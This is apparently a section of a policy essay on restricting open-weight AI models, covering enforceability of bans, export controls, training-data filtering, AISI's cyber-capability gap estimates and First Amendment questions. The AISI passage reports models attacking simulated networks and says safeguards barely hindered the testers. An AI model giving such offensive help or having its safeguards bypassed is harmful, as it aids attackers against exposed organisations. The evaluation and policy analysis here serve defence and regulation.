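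Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, has argued that a ban on hosting open-weight models and using them in business would work. Much of the evidence from internet regulation supports him. Companies that host models have customers and property to lose. A business that uses a banned model leaves a record in invoices and contracts, and its employees might report it. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a defence law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. The administration was reportedly also considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

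Private contracts already restrict hosting. The licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot evidently expects that it can find these businesses and make them pay, and a government could find them too.

The reporter Tony Peng objected that bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. This does little to weaken Mollick's proposal, which concerns businesses. But a hosting ban would not stop an attacker who has his own chips.

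Export controls have a similar limit. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. American export rules generally don't apply to information that is already public, so a government that wants to use them has to act before the weights are published or control something scarcer than a file, such as the chips needed to run the model.

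### What a ban would have to forbid

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. "Ban" can refer to at least five different laws, some much easier for a state to enforce than others.

| What the law forbids | Whom the state must reach | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing new weights | A few developers | Foreign developers' models and stolen weights |
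| Distributing them | Repositories | Torrents and foreign repositories |
| Hosting them for customers | Cloud companies | Foreign hosts and people with their own chips |
| Using them in business | Companies | Criminals, and firms that hide what they use |
| Possessing them | Anyone with a disk | Nearly every copy, unless police search private computers |

Whether a law is good enough depends on how many people must comply for it to achieve its aim. If a government wants hospitals and banks to use only models that have passed a safety test, bans on hosting other models or using them in business might persuade 95 percent of these institutions to comply, and the government could tolerate the remaining 5 percent. The same bans would do less to reduce ordinary fraud, because fraudsters have more reason to run a model themselves, but every fraudster who gives up would still be a gain.

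The calculation is different if a single misuse could kill many people. Suppose 100,000 people download a model before its danger becomes clear, and 99 percent of them obey an order to delete it. That leaves 1,000 copies, and anyone who has one can supply everybody else. For a model that dangerous, only preventing publication could come close to the threshold. MacCarthy's comparison with gun laws fails here, because a confiscated gun leaves no copies behind.

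### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to make a model less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The published model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company announced the curbs amid growing fears about AI-assisted attacks.

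The small effect is not surprising, because an attacker and a programmer fixing a bug both need to understand how software fails. A developer can't remove all of that knowledge without making the model bad at programming. The approach may work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In 2025 researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for small models. The models performed about as well as before on other subjects, and it was much harder to teach them the missing knowledge afterwards than it was with models that had other safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it.

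A state could require this kind of filtering and test for it before release. Unlike a provider's monitoring, its effect stays with every copy.

### What a delay of four to seven months is worth

Open-weight models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones, which gives people time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. AISI's tests of models released from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

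AISI made the estimate by comparing the release dates of models that performed about equally well. It gave the models 70 short tasks, at levels from technically minded beginner to expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that it thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had nobody defending them.

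The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. Safeguards barely hindered the testers.

The delay before an open model matches a closed one could give organisations time to repair their software. Suppose a new closed model finds serious flaws in widely used software, and every two months half of the organisations still exposed install the repairs. If an open model with the same skill arrived after four months, 25 percent of the organisations originally exposed would still be exposed, compared with 9 percent after seven months and 3 percent after ten. A few extra months would greatly reduce the number of organisations exposed, but would not help a hospital that never updates its computers.

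Defenders also need access to the closed model during that time. Anthropic first shared Mythos, its strongest model for finding flaws, with selected organisations such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. CEPS objects that a head start is useful only if it extends beyond companies that could already afford good security. Withdrawing a closed model can also waste part of the delay. Lawfare noted that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American government's order led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5. For the next two and a half weeks, defenders who had relied on Fable 5 could not use it, while anyone could download GLM-5.2, the most capable at hacking of the open models AISI had tested.

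The gap may change. AISI warns that its result applies only to hacking and doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. No law created the gap, but a state could lengthen it by making its own developers wait before publishing their most capable models, which would be a much smaller demand than never publishing them.

### Are weights speech?

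In the United States, a law against publishing weights would face the question that the courts left unsettled in Bernstein's case. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. In 2000 another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights fit that reasoning less well than Snuffle, which Bernstein wrote and other programmers could read. A training process produces weights, and nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. But researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them.

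Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to restrict what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, was speech. But it upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the code did, not any idea it expressed. A court could treat a model that gives capable help with a bioweapon the same way. A ban on every open model above a certain size would be harder to justify, since most of what it stopped would be harmless.

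Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections whether or not the courts require them. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove there that the First Amendment did not protect the film. A licensing office for weights could follow the same procedure under a published standard. Anthropic had none of these protections when the government ordered it to restrict Fable 5.

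Bans on hosting or business use would probably raise fewer constitutional problems, because they regulate a commercial service and leave people free to publish and study the weights. Sharma doubts that an outright ban on downloading would be lawful.

### What people would lose

Any of these restrictions would also affect people who use open models for good reasons. According to AISI, a hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, a company can adapt one to an unusual task, and no provider can change or withdraw the model without warning. Brookings says that building on an open model can cost much less in the long run than paying for a closed one.

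A ban might also leave the models in use and change only who makes them. Schiffer (2026) argues in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* that closing down American open models would push the rest of the world toward Chinese ones, which already lead in downloads on Hugging Face. Banning Chinese models in the United States would hurt the American start-ups and scientists that rely on them, as the Atlantic Council points out. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter in July warning against broad restrictions. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that the models run on, and Microsoft rents out the computers.

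Others think open models do economic harm. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Ball's worry is reasonable if a rival can give away an equally good model soon after a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars developing one. But many customers pay for hosted models because they are better or less trouble, just as listeners pay for Spotify. A company's lost profits are also a weaker reason to restrict publication than a danger to the public.

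A rule would do much less harm if it covered only models that fail a test for serious dangers, as MacCarthy proposes. Nearly all of the models on Hugging Face would be unaffected. The people who would lose access to the restricted models include safety researchers, some of them at AISI, whose work requires the weights themselves.
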